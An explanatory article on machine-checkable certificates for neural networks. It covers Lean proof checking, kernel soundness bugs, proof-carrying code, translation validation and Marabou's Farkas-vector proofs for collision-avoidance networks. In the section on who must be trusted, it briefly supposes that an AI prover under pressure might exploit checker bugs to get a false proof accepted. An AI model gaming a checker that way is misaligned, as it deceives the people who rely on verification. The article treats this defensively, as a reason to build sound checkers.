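# Machine-checkable certificates for explanations of neural networks

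## Finding an explanation and checking one

A certificate for a neural network is data that lets a program confirm a claim about the network with less work or less insight than it took to discover that the claim is true. The claim might be that an aircraft controller never advises "clear of conflict" when another plane is flying straight at it, or that a small language model reaches a certain average accuracy. Ordinary software has carried certificates since the 1990s. Neural networks have their own need for them because nobody writes down the rules a network follows. Training adjusts the network's weights, the thousands or billions of numbers inside it, until the outputs look right on a set of examples. The developers then have a working program but no explanation of why it works, and further tests only show how it behaves on more examples. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer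 trained weights into an algorithm, produces explanations, but an explanation can be persuasive and still be wrong. Writing it as a certificate would let a machine catch the mistake.

All of this depends on checking being easier than finding. Often it is, and sometimes absurdly so.

### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes the standard for such a formal proof as an exhaustive check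 down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, several checking programs written by different people had accepted it. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes in the raw form these programs read. One program, nanoda, checked it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

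Understanding the proof took longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo, and all of them had passed by 21 November. He was also writing a guide to the argument for human readers. On 22 November, his draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it proved outright. Rubinstein therefore knew that the theorem was true well before he could have explained why to a colleague. Three days later, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same statements in about 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter than the first proof. A first certificate can be far longer than necessary, though some true claims may have no short certificate.

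### Who has to be trusted

In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn gives the example of deciding whether a set of points, some joined by lines, can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the user has to believe it. A certifying program also outputs evidence. If the answer is yes, the evidence is the colouring, which anyone can check line by line. If the answer is no, the evidence is a closed loop with an odd number of points, which can't be coloured because the colours would have to alternate along it. The user doesn't need to know how the program searched, and Mehlhorn points out that its owner could keep it secret and publish only the checking program. Mehlhorn requires that the evidence exist exactly when the answer is right, that an elementary argument lead from the evidence to the answer, and that checking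 the evidence be trivial.

The *prover* is whatever finds the certificate, which may be a search program, a researcher or an AI system. The *checker* is the program that accepts or rejects the certificate. A *weak verifier* is a party that relies on the checker and has much less computing power or understanding than the prover.

*Soundness* is the guarantee that a checker accepts no false claim, and in July 2026 Lean was found to lack it. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an old puzzle about halving even numbers and tripling odd ones. Lean's own checker, the kernel, accepted the proof, but the proof was worthless because it exploited a bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped one check. A week-old version of another checker, nanoda, did make that check, but it also accepted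 the proof because of an unrelated bug.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence that stored proofs are a useless burden. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported several more kernel bugs, which an AI system from OpenAI had helped to find. Nanoda caught all of them, which partly answers Paulson. But those bugs came from a well-intentioned search, whereas the Collatz proof relied on two bugs at once, and a capable prover under pressure to succeed might do the same. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this worry theoretical so far because he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone asked it to.

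The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what it appears to mean. By design, it excludes the prover. The chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* in Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code. One effort to shrink the trusted base is con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision and which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false statement. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that the compiler and other software con-leche runs on may still have bugs, and that the proof assumes set theory is consistent. The assurance is also slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche.

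The statement being proved remains in the trusted base whatever checker is used. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to trust, because it is one line long and experts had already vetted it in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, is harder to trust because its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

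Neural networks are worse off still. No library contains a definition of "pedestrian".

### What a network computes

A feed-forward network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers, one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds some constants, and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. The most common such function is ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A layer with ReLU computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W is the table of weights, and b is the list of constants. The last layer usually has no ReLU.

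Here is a complete network with one input, three ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 5 · ReLU(x − 2)

For inputs between −1 and 1, the last unit returns zero and the other two add up to |x|. At x = 3, the last unit returns a nonzero value, and the output is 8.

Once we fix which units in a ReLU network return zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to reason about. But a network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on-off patterns, and a proof about many inputs may have to deal with a great many of them.

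A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then updates the vectors in rounds. In an attention step, each position in the sequence computes a score for every position it can use information from, usually itself and the earlier ones. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Each position then averages information from those positions, weighted by the shares, and adds the result to its own vector. Most transformers alternate attention with small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score.

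Attention makes it harder to prove things about a network. The attention weights depend on the input, and they multiply values that also depend on the input. Computing the weights also involves exponentials, so fixing which units are on no longer reduces the network to a linear formula.

### Saying what the network should do

A *specification* is the precise statement that a certificate is supposed to establish. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form: for every input x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds. Here f is the network, P is a condition on its inputs, and Q is a condition on its outputs. A *neural network verifier* is a tool that tries to prove a specification or find an input that violates it.

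A *local property* covers all inputs in a small region, usually around one example. The standard case is robustness, which requires that no tiny change to a picture x̂ changes the network's output by much. Formally, every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε must satisfy ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ, where f is the network, the bars measure distance, and ε and δ are small numbers that someone has to choose. A network can be robust around x̂ and still be wrong about it, and the property doesn't cover pictures outside the region.

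A *global property* is a claim about all inputs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) discusses a network that controls the brakes of a car following another. Let p be the gap between the cars, v the speed at which it closes and B a fixed braking force, measured as deceleration. Braking at B uses up a distance of v²/2B. The specification requires the network to brake at least as hard as B whenever p is larger than v²/2B. Together with the equations of motion, this implies that the cars never touch. Global claims can also be about averages. If the inputs to the three-unit network above are spread evenly from −1 to 3, its output equals |x| on exactly 75% of them.

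Many useful specifications cover far more than the surroundings of one example but far less than every possible input. The rule about oncoming aircraft, for instance, covers a range of distances, angles and speeds.

Verifiers already answer such questions, but certificates are still useful because verifiers have bugs and rounding errors. Komendantskaya notes that proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible, because it is a large library that runs on several platforms. It is more practical to have the verifier output evidence and then check that evidence, as other branches of software verification already do, provided the checker is much simpler than the verifier and has strong guarantees of its own.

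### Three meanings of "explanation"

People use the word for quite different things, and the three-unit network is small enough to show them all.

One explanation is meant for people: "the network measures how far its input is from zero." It is short and helpful, but it leaves out which inputs it covers, and it is false at x = 3.

Another is a claim about which parts matter, in this case that the first two units do and the third can be removed. Interpretability researchers call the parts that matter a *circuit*, and a common way to test one is to disable everything else and see whether the outputs on some sample inputs stay the same. With samples between −1 and 1, this circuit would pass every time. A single sample above 2 would make it fail, but the test might not include one.

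The argument is a formal object that a program can check. For every x from −1 to 1, x − 2 is at most −1, so the third unit returns 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit returns x and the second returns 0. If x < 0, the first returns 0 and the second returns −x. In both cases the output is |x|. A checker can confirm this using the weights and some arithmetic, without any notion of distance. The argument contains the claim about the circuit and the range on which it holds.

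The formal version takes four sentences for three units. No one knows yet whether it's possible to write one for a large network that establishes something worth knowing. The proof might be as long as a list of every case, or it might be short only because it claims almost nothing.

### Four questions to ask of a certificate

A certificate's usefulness depends on the claim it proves. A checker will accept a proof that a network's accuracy is at least 0%, which is true but useless. Such a bound is called *vacuous*, and nearly vacuous bounds can seem meaningful in an abstract. It also matters whether the claim is about the network or about the world. The braking specification constrains a function of two numbers, and somebody else has to show that the sensors deliver the right ones.

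Ideally, a proof would cover the inputs that the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues observe that in most cases nobody has a mathematical definition of those inputs. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example. A proof can be correct for all of these regions and still not cover an input unlike the training examples, such as a camera image taken on a foggy morning.

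One has to trust the checker and the specification, as with Lean. With networks, one also has to trust that the object in the proof matches the program that runs. Many proofs treat the weights and the arithmetic as exact, while the deployed network rounds at every step. The verifier also typically works on a translation of the network into ONNX, a file format whose documentation does not define every operation precisely.

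The weak verifier must have enough computing resources to do the checking, and how much it needs depends on how many certificates the job takes. Sutherland's fastest check of the Riemann proof needed about 50 gigabytes of memory and a few minutes on a large machine. That is very little for a theorem that settles its question for good, but far too much for a claim about inputs near a single photograph when a million more photographs are waiting to be checked.

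## Proof-carrying code and translation validation

In the 1990s, operating-system designers needed a way to run code they couldn't trust. A typical example was the packet filter, a short routine that checks each message arriving over a network and determines whether to pass it to an application. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a single stray write to memory there can crash the machine. Kernels usually interpreted the filter one instruction at a time and checked every memory access, which was safe but slow. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) introduced *proof-carrying code*, which lets an application's developer supply the filter as machine code if it comes with a proof of its safety.

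### A program that arrives with its proof

The host, here the kernel, first publishes a safety policy. The policy has a precondition, which states what the host guarantees when it calls the code, and a set of inference rules that proofs may use. It also has a condition generator, a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program never makes a forbidden memory access.

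Take a kernel table in which each entry has two words: a tag and, eight bytes later, some data. The policy lets a user's code read both words of its own entry but write the data only if the tag isn't zero. Necula and Lee wrote a seven-instruction program that adds one to the data when the tag allows it. The generator goes through the program from the last instruction back to the first. At every read it adds the condition that the address is readable, at every write it adds the condition that the address is writable, and at a branch it produces one condition for each direction. For this program, the result is essentially:

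For every address r and every state of memory that satisfy the precondition, r and r + 8 are readable, and if the word at r is not zero, r + 8 is writable.

The producer of the code proves this formula and attaches the proof. The formula follows almost immediately from the precondition. The only step that takes care is showing that adding 8 to an address and then subtracting 8 gives the same address in 64-bit arithmetic, because the program computes the tag's address that way. The host then runs the generator itself on the code it received and checks the proof against the resulting formula. Altering the code in transit usually changes the formula, so the original proof fails the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code is also safe. The proof checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds on this example.

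Necula and Lee then certified four packet filters on a 175 MHz workstation. IP, ARP and TCP are network protocols. The sizes include the code, the proof and a table for decoding the proof.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Total size (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
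| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. A theorem prover that Necula and Lee called a toy needed 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times longer than checking took. The filters ran about ten times faster than interpreted ones. The TCP filter made up for its checking time after 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic on the network they measured.

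The host is guaranteed only what the policy covers. The policy lets the filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, lets it write only to the scratch area, and prevents endless loops by allowing only forward branches. It doesn't require the filter to select the right packets, so a filter that discarded every packet would satisfy it.

None of these filters contains a loop. Loops make proofs much harder because the generator can't simply work backwards through code that will run an unknown number of times. The producer has to add a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. The formula then requires that the invariant hold on entry, that each iteration preserve it, and that it imply the conditions the rest of the program depends on. Necula and Lee had to write the invariant by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine.

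Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, names invariants as the main reason that certification is hard. His example, a loop that adds up the integers in a list, was an easy case. The invariant is only that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer, and both facts can be read off the types in the source program. He therefore expected compilers to write such proofs while translating. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) demonstrated a Java compiler that produces machine code along with a proof that the code respects Java's typing rules.

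A system with a short proof checker can still have a large trusted base. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* counts about 26,000 lines of trusted code in one of Necula's later systems, of which 1,400 are in the proof checker and 23,000 are in the condition generator. A mistake in the generator could cause the system to accept an unsafe program.

### Checking each run of a compiler

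A compiler translates source code into something closer to machine code, and a faulty one can break a correct program. Proving a compiler correct takes a lot of work, and the proof must be redone with every revision. In *Translation Validation*, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998) proposed checking each run of the compiler instead. An analyser compares the source program with the output and either finds a case where they behave differently or produces a proof that they agree. A separate program, simple enough for a person to verify by reading it, then checks the proof.

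Their compiler translated SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. In their example, the program reads a number, counts down from it to 1 and then reads another. SIGNAL does each step of the countdown at once, while the C version needs several instructions, so the analyser compares the variables at only one line of the C loop, where each step is complete. It can work out the relation between the programs automatically because this compiler always produces loops of the same shape. In proof-carrying code, a program generates the verification condition, but people had to write the loop invariants. Pnueli and colleagues saw their automatic method as an advantage over proof-carrying code, though they wrote, not quite accurately, that people generate its verification condition by hand.

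Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, took the idea to GCC, the compiler that builds the Linux kernel. One of his examples is a loop that fills an array. Here it is before and after optimisation, with simpler variable names:

```
Before                      After

i = 0                       j = 0
while i < n:                if n > 0:
    a[i] = g*i + 3              s = g
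    i = i + 1                   v = 3
return i                        repeat:
                                    a[j] = v
                                    j = j + 1
                                    v = v + s
                                while j < n
                            return j
```

The optimised version replaces a multiplication in every round with an addition. To show that the programs agree, we need a relation between their variables that holds whenever both are about to run the body of the loop:

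i = j, s = g, and v = g·i + 3

On entry, i and j are both 0 and v is 3, which equals g·0 + 3. If the relation holds at the start of a round, both programs write the same value to the same place in the array. Then i and j each go up by one and v goes up by g, from g·i + 3 to g·(i + 1) + 3, so the relation holds again. Since i and j stay equal, both loops stop at the same time and return the same number. If n is zero or less, both programs skip the loop and return 0. This proves the equivalence for every n and every g without running either program.

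If i runs past the end of the array, however, the write to a[i] might overwrite g. The original program would then use the new value of g, while the optimised one would keep using the old copy in s. GCC and Necula's validator both assume that this overwrite never happens, so the validator wouldn't detect the difference.

The relation also explains the optimisation well, because it gives the meaning of each variable in the faster program. Necula suggested that compilers could output such relations for this purpose. GCC didn't output them, so his validator inferred them by comparing the program before and after each compiler pass.

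The validator was about 10,500 lines long, roughly the size of one GCC pass. Necula ran it while compiling GCC itself (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions). It failed to prove 0.01% of the required conditions for GCC's instruction scheduling, and 3.5% for the pass that reuses already computed values. Each failure raises an alarm, and for some optimisations about 10% of functions raised a false one. Validating a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself. On an older version of GCC with known bugs, the validator caught both bugs that Necula tried, though one alarm came with three false ones in a 100-line program. False alarms only waste time, but a bug in the validator could let a wrong translation through, because this system has no separate checker.

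### Evidence for a single answer

Proof-carrying code covers everything a program might do, whereas a certifying algorithm, such as the two-colouring program described earlier, proves only that one output is right for one input. Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher adopted certifying algorithms as a design principle after finding a bug in their own routine for testing whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines. By 2011 they and their co-authors knew of more than 100 such algorithms. They also proved that a programmer can, in theory, make any deterministic program certify its answers in a weak sense without slowing it down much. But the construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, and nobody has one for an image classifier.

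SAT solvers, which are closer to neural network verifiers, look for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. If they find some, anyone can check them. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is harder to trust because there is nothing to look at, so solvers write a proof log. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a four-clause example:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

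The first of the log's two steps adds the clause "x", with a hint to use clauses 1 and 2. If x were false, clause 1 would make y true, and clause 2 would then fail. The second step derives a contradiction, with a hint to use the new clause and clauses 3 and 4. Since x is true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 fails. The checker only follows the hints, without searching.

Earlier formats had no hints, so the checker had to find the relevant clauses itself, but the hinted format, LRAT, has made checking faster than solving, according to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026). *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024), which uses a related kind of solver, reports that solvers have commonly produced logs since 2013 and that competitions require them.

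There is still some reason to distrust such logs. Philipp had AI agents build formally verified checkers and found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it had received. Mutation testing, which introduces small errors on purpose, also exposed a gap in his own checkers. With two exit commands swapped, one of them still passed formal verification, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp then extended the verification to cover how the program reports its verdict.

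Network verifiers also give one answer that is easier to check than the other. If a verifier finds an input that violates the specification, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input, but if it reports that no such input exists, the user needs further evidence. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that untrusted solvers export this evidence as lists of fractions, which a checker can confirm in exact arithmetic.

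### Two kinds of certificate for a network

Proof-carrying code corresponds to a *property certificate*, which proves that a network's weights satisfy some policy. Translation validation corresponds to an *equivalence certificate*, which proves that the network's outputs match those of a simpler program, exactly or within a stated error, on a stated set of inputs.

For the three-unit network introduced earlier, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 5 · ReLU(x − 2), a property certificate might prove that the output lies between 0 and 1 for every x from −1 to 1. The earlier argument that the output equals |x| on that range is an equivalence certificate, and it implies the same bound because |x| is between 0 and 1 there. Necula hoped for the same benefit with compilers, where a relation between the source program and the machine code could turn proofs about the source into proofs about the machine code.

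Loop invariants correspond to claims about a network's activations, the values its hidden units return. A feed-forward network has no loops, so in principle a proof could cover every on-off pattern of the units without using such claims. But Necula and Lee warned that proofs can grow exponentially for programs with long series of branches and no loops in between. They hadn't run into this problem, and they suspected this was because people had written all their programs and people find such code hard to understand. A ReLU network is a program of this kind, with a branch at every unit, but it isn't written by hand.

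Their remedy was to add invariants even where there is no loop, so that the proof breaks into shorter pieces. In a network, these would be claims about the activations between layers, and the proof needs the right ones. Suppose we prove that, for x from −1 to 1, the first two units each return a value between 0 and 1 and the third returns 0. Then the output is at most 2, which is true but too weak. If we also prove that the first two units are never both above zero, the bound drops to 1. Interpretability researchers look for such facts, so a good explanation of a network could supply the invariants for a proof.

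Marabou, a network verifier, produces property certificates, while certified circuits are closer to equivalence certificates over a region of inputs. *BlockCert* (2025), which attaches certificates to simplified replacements for parts of a language model, cites proof-carrying code as its inspiration.

### What a trained network lacks

A validator can compare GCC's output with the source program, but it can compare a trained network only with examples. Someone therefore has to come up with a simpler program before anyone can prove the network equivalent to it, and there may be no simple program that fits. Necula's validator also relied on GCC making limited changes in each pass and keeping the serial numbers of most instructions, whereas training leaves no comparable record linking an algorithm to the weights.

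Some networks do have a source. When engineers compress a trained network or convert it to another file format, they can compare the new network with the old one. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a suitable specification, which requires two networks to give outputs within ε of each other on the same input, or else to rank the same classes highest. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a small network from a specification, and an accompanying certificate specifies the inputs and arithmetic for which the network is exact.

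Neural networks also lack type declarations. In Java, the programmer declares that a variable holds a list or an integer, and the compiler can build invariants from the declarations. A hidden unit returns a number, and nobody has declared what it stands for. Komendantskaya points out that robustness can serve as a type for a whole network, since it restricts the inputs and outputs. But it provides no invariants for the layers in between. Even a known invariant may be hard to write down. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, VNN-LIB, the standard language for network specifications, has no way to refer to hidden units. It also can't refer to two networks at once, so users need special tools to state that two networks are equivalent.

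The host in proof-carrying code also has an obvious policy to publish, because every filter should stay within its own memory. Neural networks in general have no comparable policy, and for many tasks nobody has agreed on one.

When a producer can't prove that some code is safe, Necula and Lee let the producer add run-time checks that make the proof easier. A car's designers could do the same for a neural network by adding a few lines of ordinary code that override it whenever it brakes less than the specification requires. The specification would then hold whatever the network's weights were. This works for braking because the added code can calculate the required force from the gap and the closing speed. It wouldn't work for a network that has to recognise pedestrians, because the added code would have to recognise them too.

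### Proofs about a program with a network inside it

Komendantskaya's *proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code* is a program that combines ordinary code with a neural network and comes with a proof about the whole. In her braking example, the goal is that the cars never touch, but the network doesn't work with metres or metres per second. Its developers scale the sensor readings to numbers between −1 and 1 before feeding them in, and they convert its output back into a braking force. She divides the proof into three statements:

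Ξ(f)

for every g, if Ξ(g) then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)

for every h, if Φ(h) then Ψ(s(h))

Here f is the network, e scales its inputs, u converts its output back, and s is the rest of the program. The small circles mean that one function's output goes into the next, from right to left. Ξ is the braking rule in scaled numbers, Φ is the same rule in physical units, and Ψ is the claim that the cars never touch. Only Ξ(f) concerns the network's weights. The other statements cover any network that obeys the rule, so developers who retrain the network without changing the rule or the scaling need to re-prove only Ξ(f).

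Network verifiers can prove Ξ(f), but their input languages are too limited for claims about whole programs, while general proof assistants handle low-level claims about weights poorly. The Vehicle language lets a developer write the specification once and sends its parts to different tools. In 2025 it could send Ξ(f) only to Marabou and the claims about the wider program only to Agda, a proof assistant. Komendantskaya wanted it to support other tools, such as KeYmaera X, which can reason about the differential equations that describe the cars' motion.

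She also wants the specification to guide training. A *differentiable logic* turns a logical statement into a number that measures how badly a network violates it, and the developers train the network to reduce that number. The number must change smoothly as the weights change. This is hard to arrange for statements that begin "for every input", as most useful specifications do, because most results about these logics cover only simpler statements. A low number doesn't prove Ξ(f), so the developers still have to run a verifier on the trained network and may have to retrain it if the verifier finds a violation.

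## Marabou's proofs for an aircraft collision-avoidance network

A counterexample, an input that violates the specification, is its own certificate because anyone can check it by running the network on it. But when a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, the user sees only the word UNSAT, short for "unsatisfiable". Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) knew of no verifier that could support an UNSAT result with evidence, so in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* they extended Marabou to write a proof each time it reports UNSAT.

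Marabou repeatedly rearranges large systems of equations in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every value to a fixed number of digits. The rounding errors can build up until Marabou rules out an input that does violate the specification.

Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem, so a solution is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find. If every UNSAT answer had a short proof, NP would equal coNP. Whether they are equal is an open question, and most researchers expect them to differ, so Marabou's proofs are not guaranteed to be short.

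### The network as a list of constraints

Isac and colleagues explain their method on a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂

f₁ = ReLU(b₁)

b₂ = −2f₁

f₂ = ReLU(b₂)

y = f₂

The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The claim is that the output y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. To prove it, Marabou assumes that some input gives such an output and looks for a contradiction.

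Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs. Marabou handles the linear part with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding values that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Each ReLU has two linear phases. It is either on, with b ≥ 0 and f = b, or off, with b ≤ 0 and f = 0.

Marabou first looks for a contradiction in the linear constraints alone. If it finds none, but its values for the variables violate a ReLU, it picks a ReLU and treats the two phases as separate problems. It may have to split these again, so the search forms a tree. If every leaf contains a contradiction, no counterexample exists. In the example, Marabou splits on the first unit and then splits the "on" branch on the second, which makes three leaves.

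Each leaf needs evidence that its linear constraints contradict each other. Farkas' lemma, an old result about linear inequalities, says what that evidence looks like. Write every equation so that its right-hand side is 0, and collect the equations as the rows of a matrix A. Let V be the list of variables, with lower bounds l and upper bounds u. The constraints

A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u

have no solution exactly when there is a list of multipliers w, one for each row, such that w·A·V is negative for every V within the bounds. Since every row equals 0, any sum of multiples of rows must also equal 0, and a number can't be both 0 and negative. The list w is a *Farkas vector*, a recipe for adding constraints together until they contradict each other.

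Checking the recipe takes only multiplication and addition. If the rows add up to c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ, the sum is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. If this largest value is below 0, the leaf is contradictory.

### Checking the three leaves by hand

The rows for the example are:

(1) x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0

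(2) −2f₁ − b₂ = 0

(3) f₂ − y = 0

(4) b₁ − f₁ = 0, if the first unit is on

(5) b₂ − f₂ = 0, if the second unit is on

In the leaf where the first unit is off, b₁ is at most 0. The Farkas vector is (−1, 0, 0), which multiplies row 1 by −1 and the other rows by 0. That gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0. But x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and b₁ is at most 0, so the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1.

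**First unit on, second unit off.** Here f₂ is 0, while the supposed counterexample needs y to be at least 0.25. Row 3 alone gives f₂ − y ≤ 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The paper's certificate for this leaf is only the name f₂, because the query already lists 0.25 as a lower bound for f₂.

**Both units on.** Now b₂ is at least 0, and all five rows apply. The Farkas vector is (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), so we add −2 times row 1, row 2, and −2 times row 4:

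(−2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2b₁) + (−2f₁ − b₂) + (−2b₁ + 2f₁) = −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂

The terms in b₁ and f₁ cancel. What remains should equal 0, but it is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2.

Every input falls under one of these three cases, so the claim holds.

The paper's version of the query also caps b₁ at 0.5, which is wrong because x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 for every allowed input. None of the three vectors uses the cap, so the error doesn't affect them. If a real query contained a wrong bound like this, a verifier could derive almost any conclusion from it, and every leaf would pass the check.

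### Where the vectors come from

The simplex algorithm adds multiples of equations to other equations, so Marabou can produce a Farkas vector by recording the multiples. Marabou also spends much of its time tightening bounds. For instance, row 1 gives b₁ ≥ 2 − 1 = 1. A run can include many thousands of such deductions, and most may not be used in the final contradiction, so storing a separate proof for each would waste memory.

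Isac and colleagues had Marabou keep just two vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector shows how to derive the bound directly from the rows and the bounds given at that point in the tree, however many steps Marabou took to find it. Here is how Marabou arrives at the vector for the third leaf:

| Deduction | Vector |
|---|---|
| b₁ ≥ 1, from row 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
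| f₁ ≥ 1, from row 4 | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| b₂ ≤ −2, from row 2 | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

The last line is −2 times the vector above it, plus row 2. Since the second unit is on, b₂ is also at least 0, so the two bounds contradict each other.

Some deductions depend on a ReLU and not on any row. If f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, then b is also at most 5. Marabou records such a deduction as a *lemma*, which contains a Farkas vector for the starting bound and the name of the rule applied. The 2022 version had five rules for ReLUs. Two pass a positive lower bound between a unit's input and output, one in each direction. A third passes any upper bound on the output to the input, as in the example above. A fourth passes a positive upper bound on the input to the output, and the fifth sets the output to 0 if the input is never positive. A lemma stays valid everywhere in the tree below the node where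 Marabou recorded it. If it shows that a unit is always on or always off there, Marabou doesn't need to split on that unit.

### What the checker does

The checker receives the query and the proof tree, and goes through the tree from the root:

1. It confirms that the constraints at the root match the original query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, and adds each phase's constraints to its branch.
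3. At each lemma, it recalculates the starting bound from the Farkas vector and confirms that a permitted rule leads to the new bound.
4. At each leaf, it adds up the rows as the Farkas vector directs and confirms that the largest possible total is negative.

It doesn't search for anything or decide where to split. It doesn't even divide, which helps to keep rounding errors small.

### 1.46 million leaves

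Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for airborne collision avoidance, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. They checked four specifications on every network, and Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries. Together, the proofs had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per proof.

The checker rejected 77 leaves from 16 of the 113 queries, and a single query accounted for a large share of them. The researchers passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that each was contradictory. Marabou's answers were therefore all correct, although some of its proofs were faulty. Anyone who accepts those 16 proofs must also trust cvc5, unless it produces its own proofs to fill the gaps, as Isac and colleagues suggest.

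Writing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. The true overhead may have been higher, because the researchers had to switch off several bound-tightening methods that couldn't yet produce proofs. Checking the proofs was faster than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which probably means it took about a third as long. The difference was much larger for Necula and Lee's packet filters, whose proofs took thousands of times longer to find than to check.

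A later experiment suggests that much of the checking was unnecessary. Marabou records lemmas before it is clear which ones the proof will need. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work backwards from each leaf to see which bounds its Farkas vector uses. If a bound came from a lemma, they keep that lemma and any others that its own proof uses, and discard the rest. They then look for lemmas that a leaf can do without because its total would stay negative. For example, if the total is −2 and dropping a lemma would raise it by 1, the leaf doesn't need that lemma.

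The table gives averages before and after trimming. A proof's length is the number of its Farkas vectors, counting both lemmas and leaves.

| Networks | ReLU units | Proof length | Solving time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 8 |
| Control systems | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 14 → 3 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |

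Before trimming, the proofs for the digit network took longer to check than to find. A user would still have gained an independent check by a simpler program, but could have run another verifier in the same time. After trimming, checking took about a sixth as long as solving.

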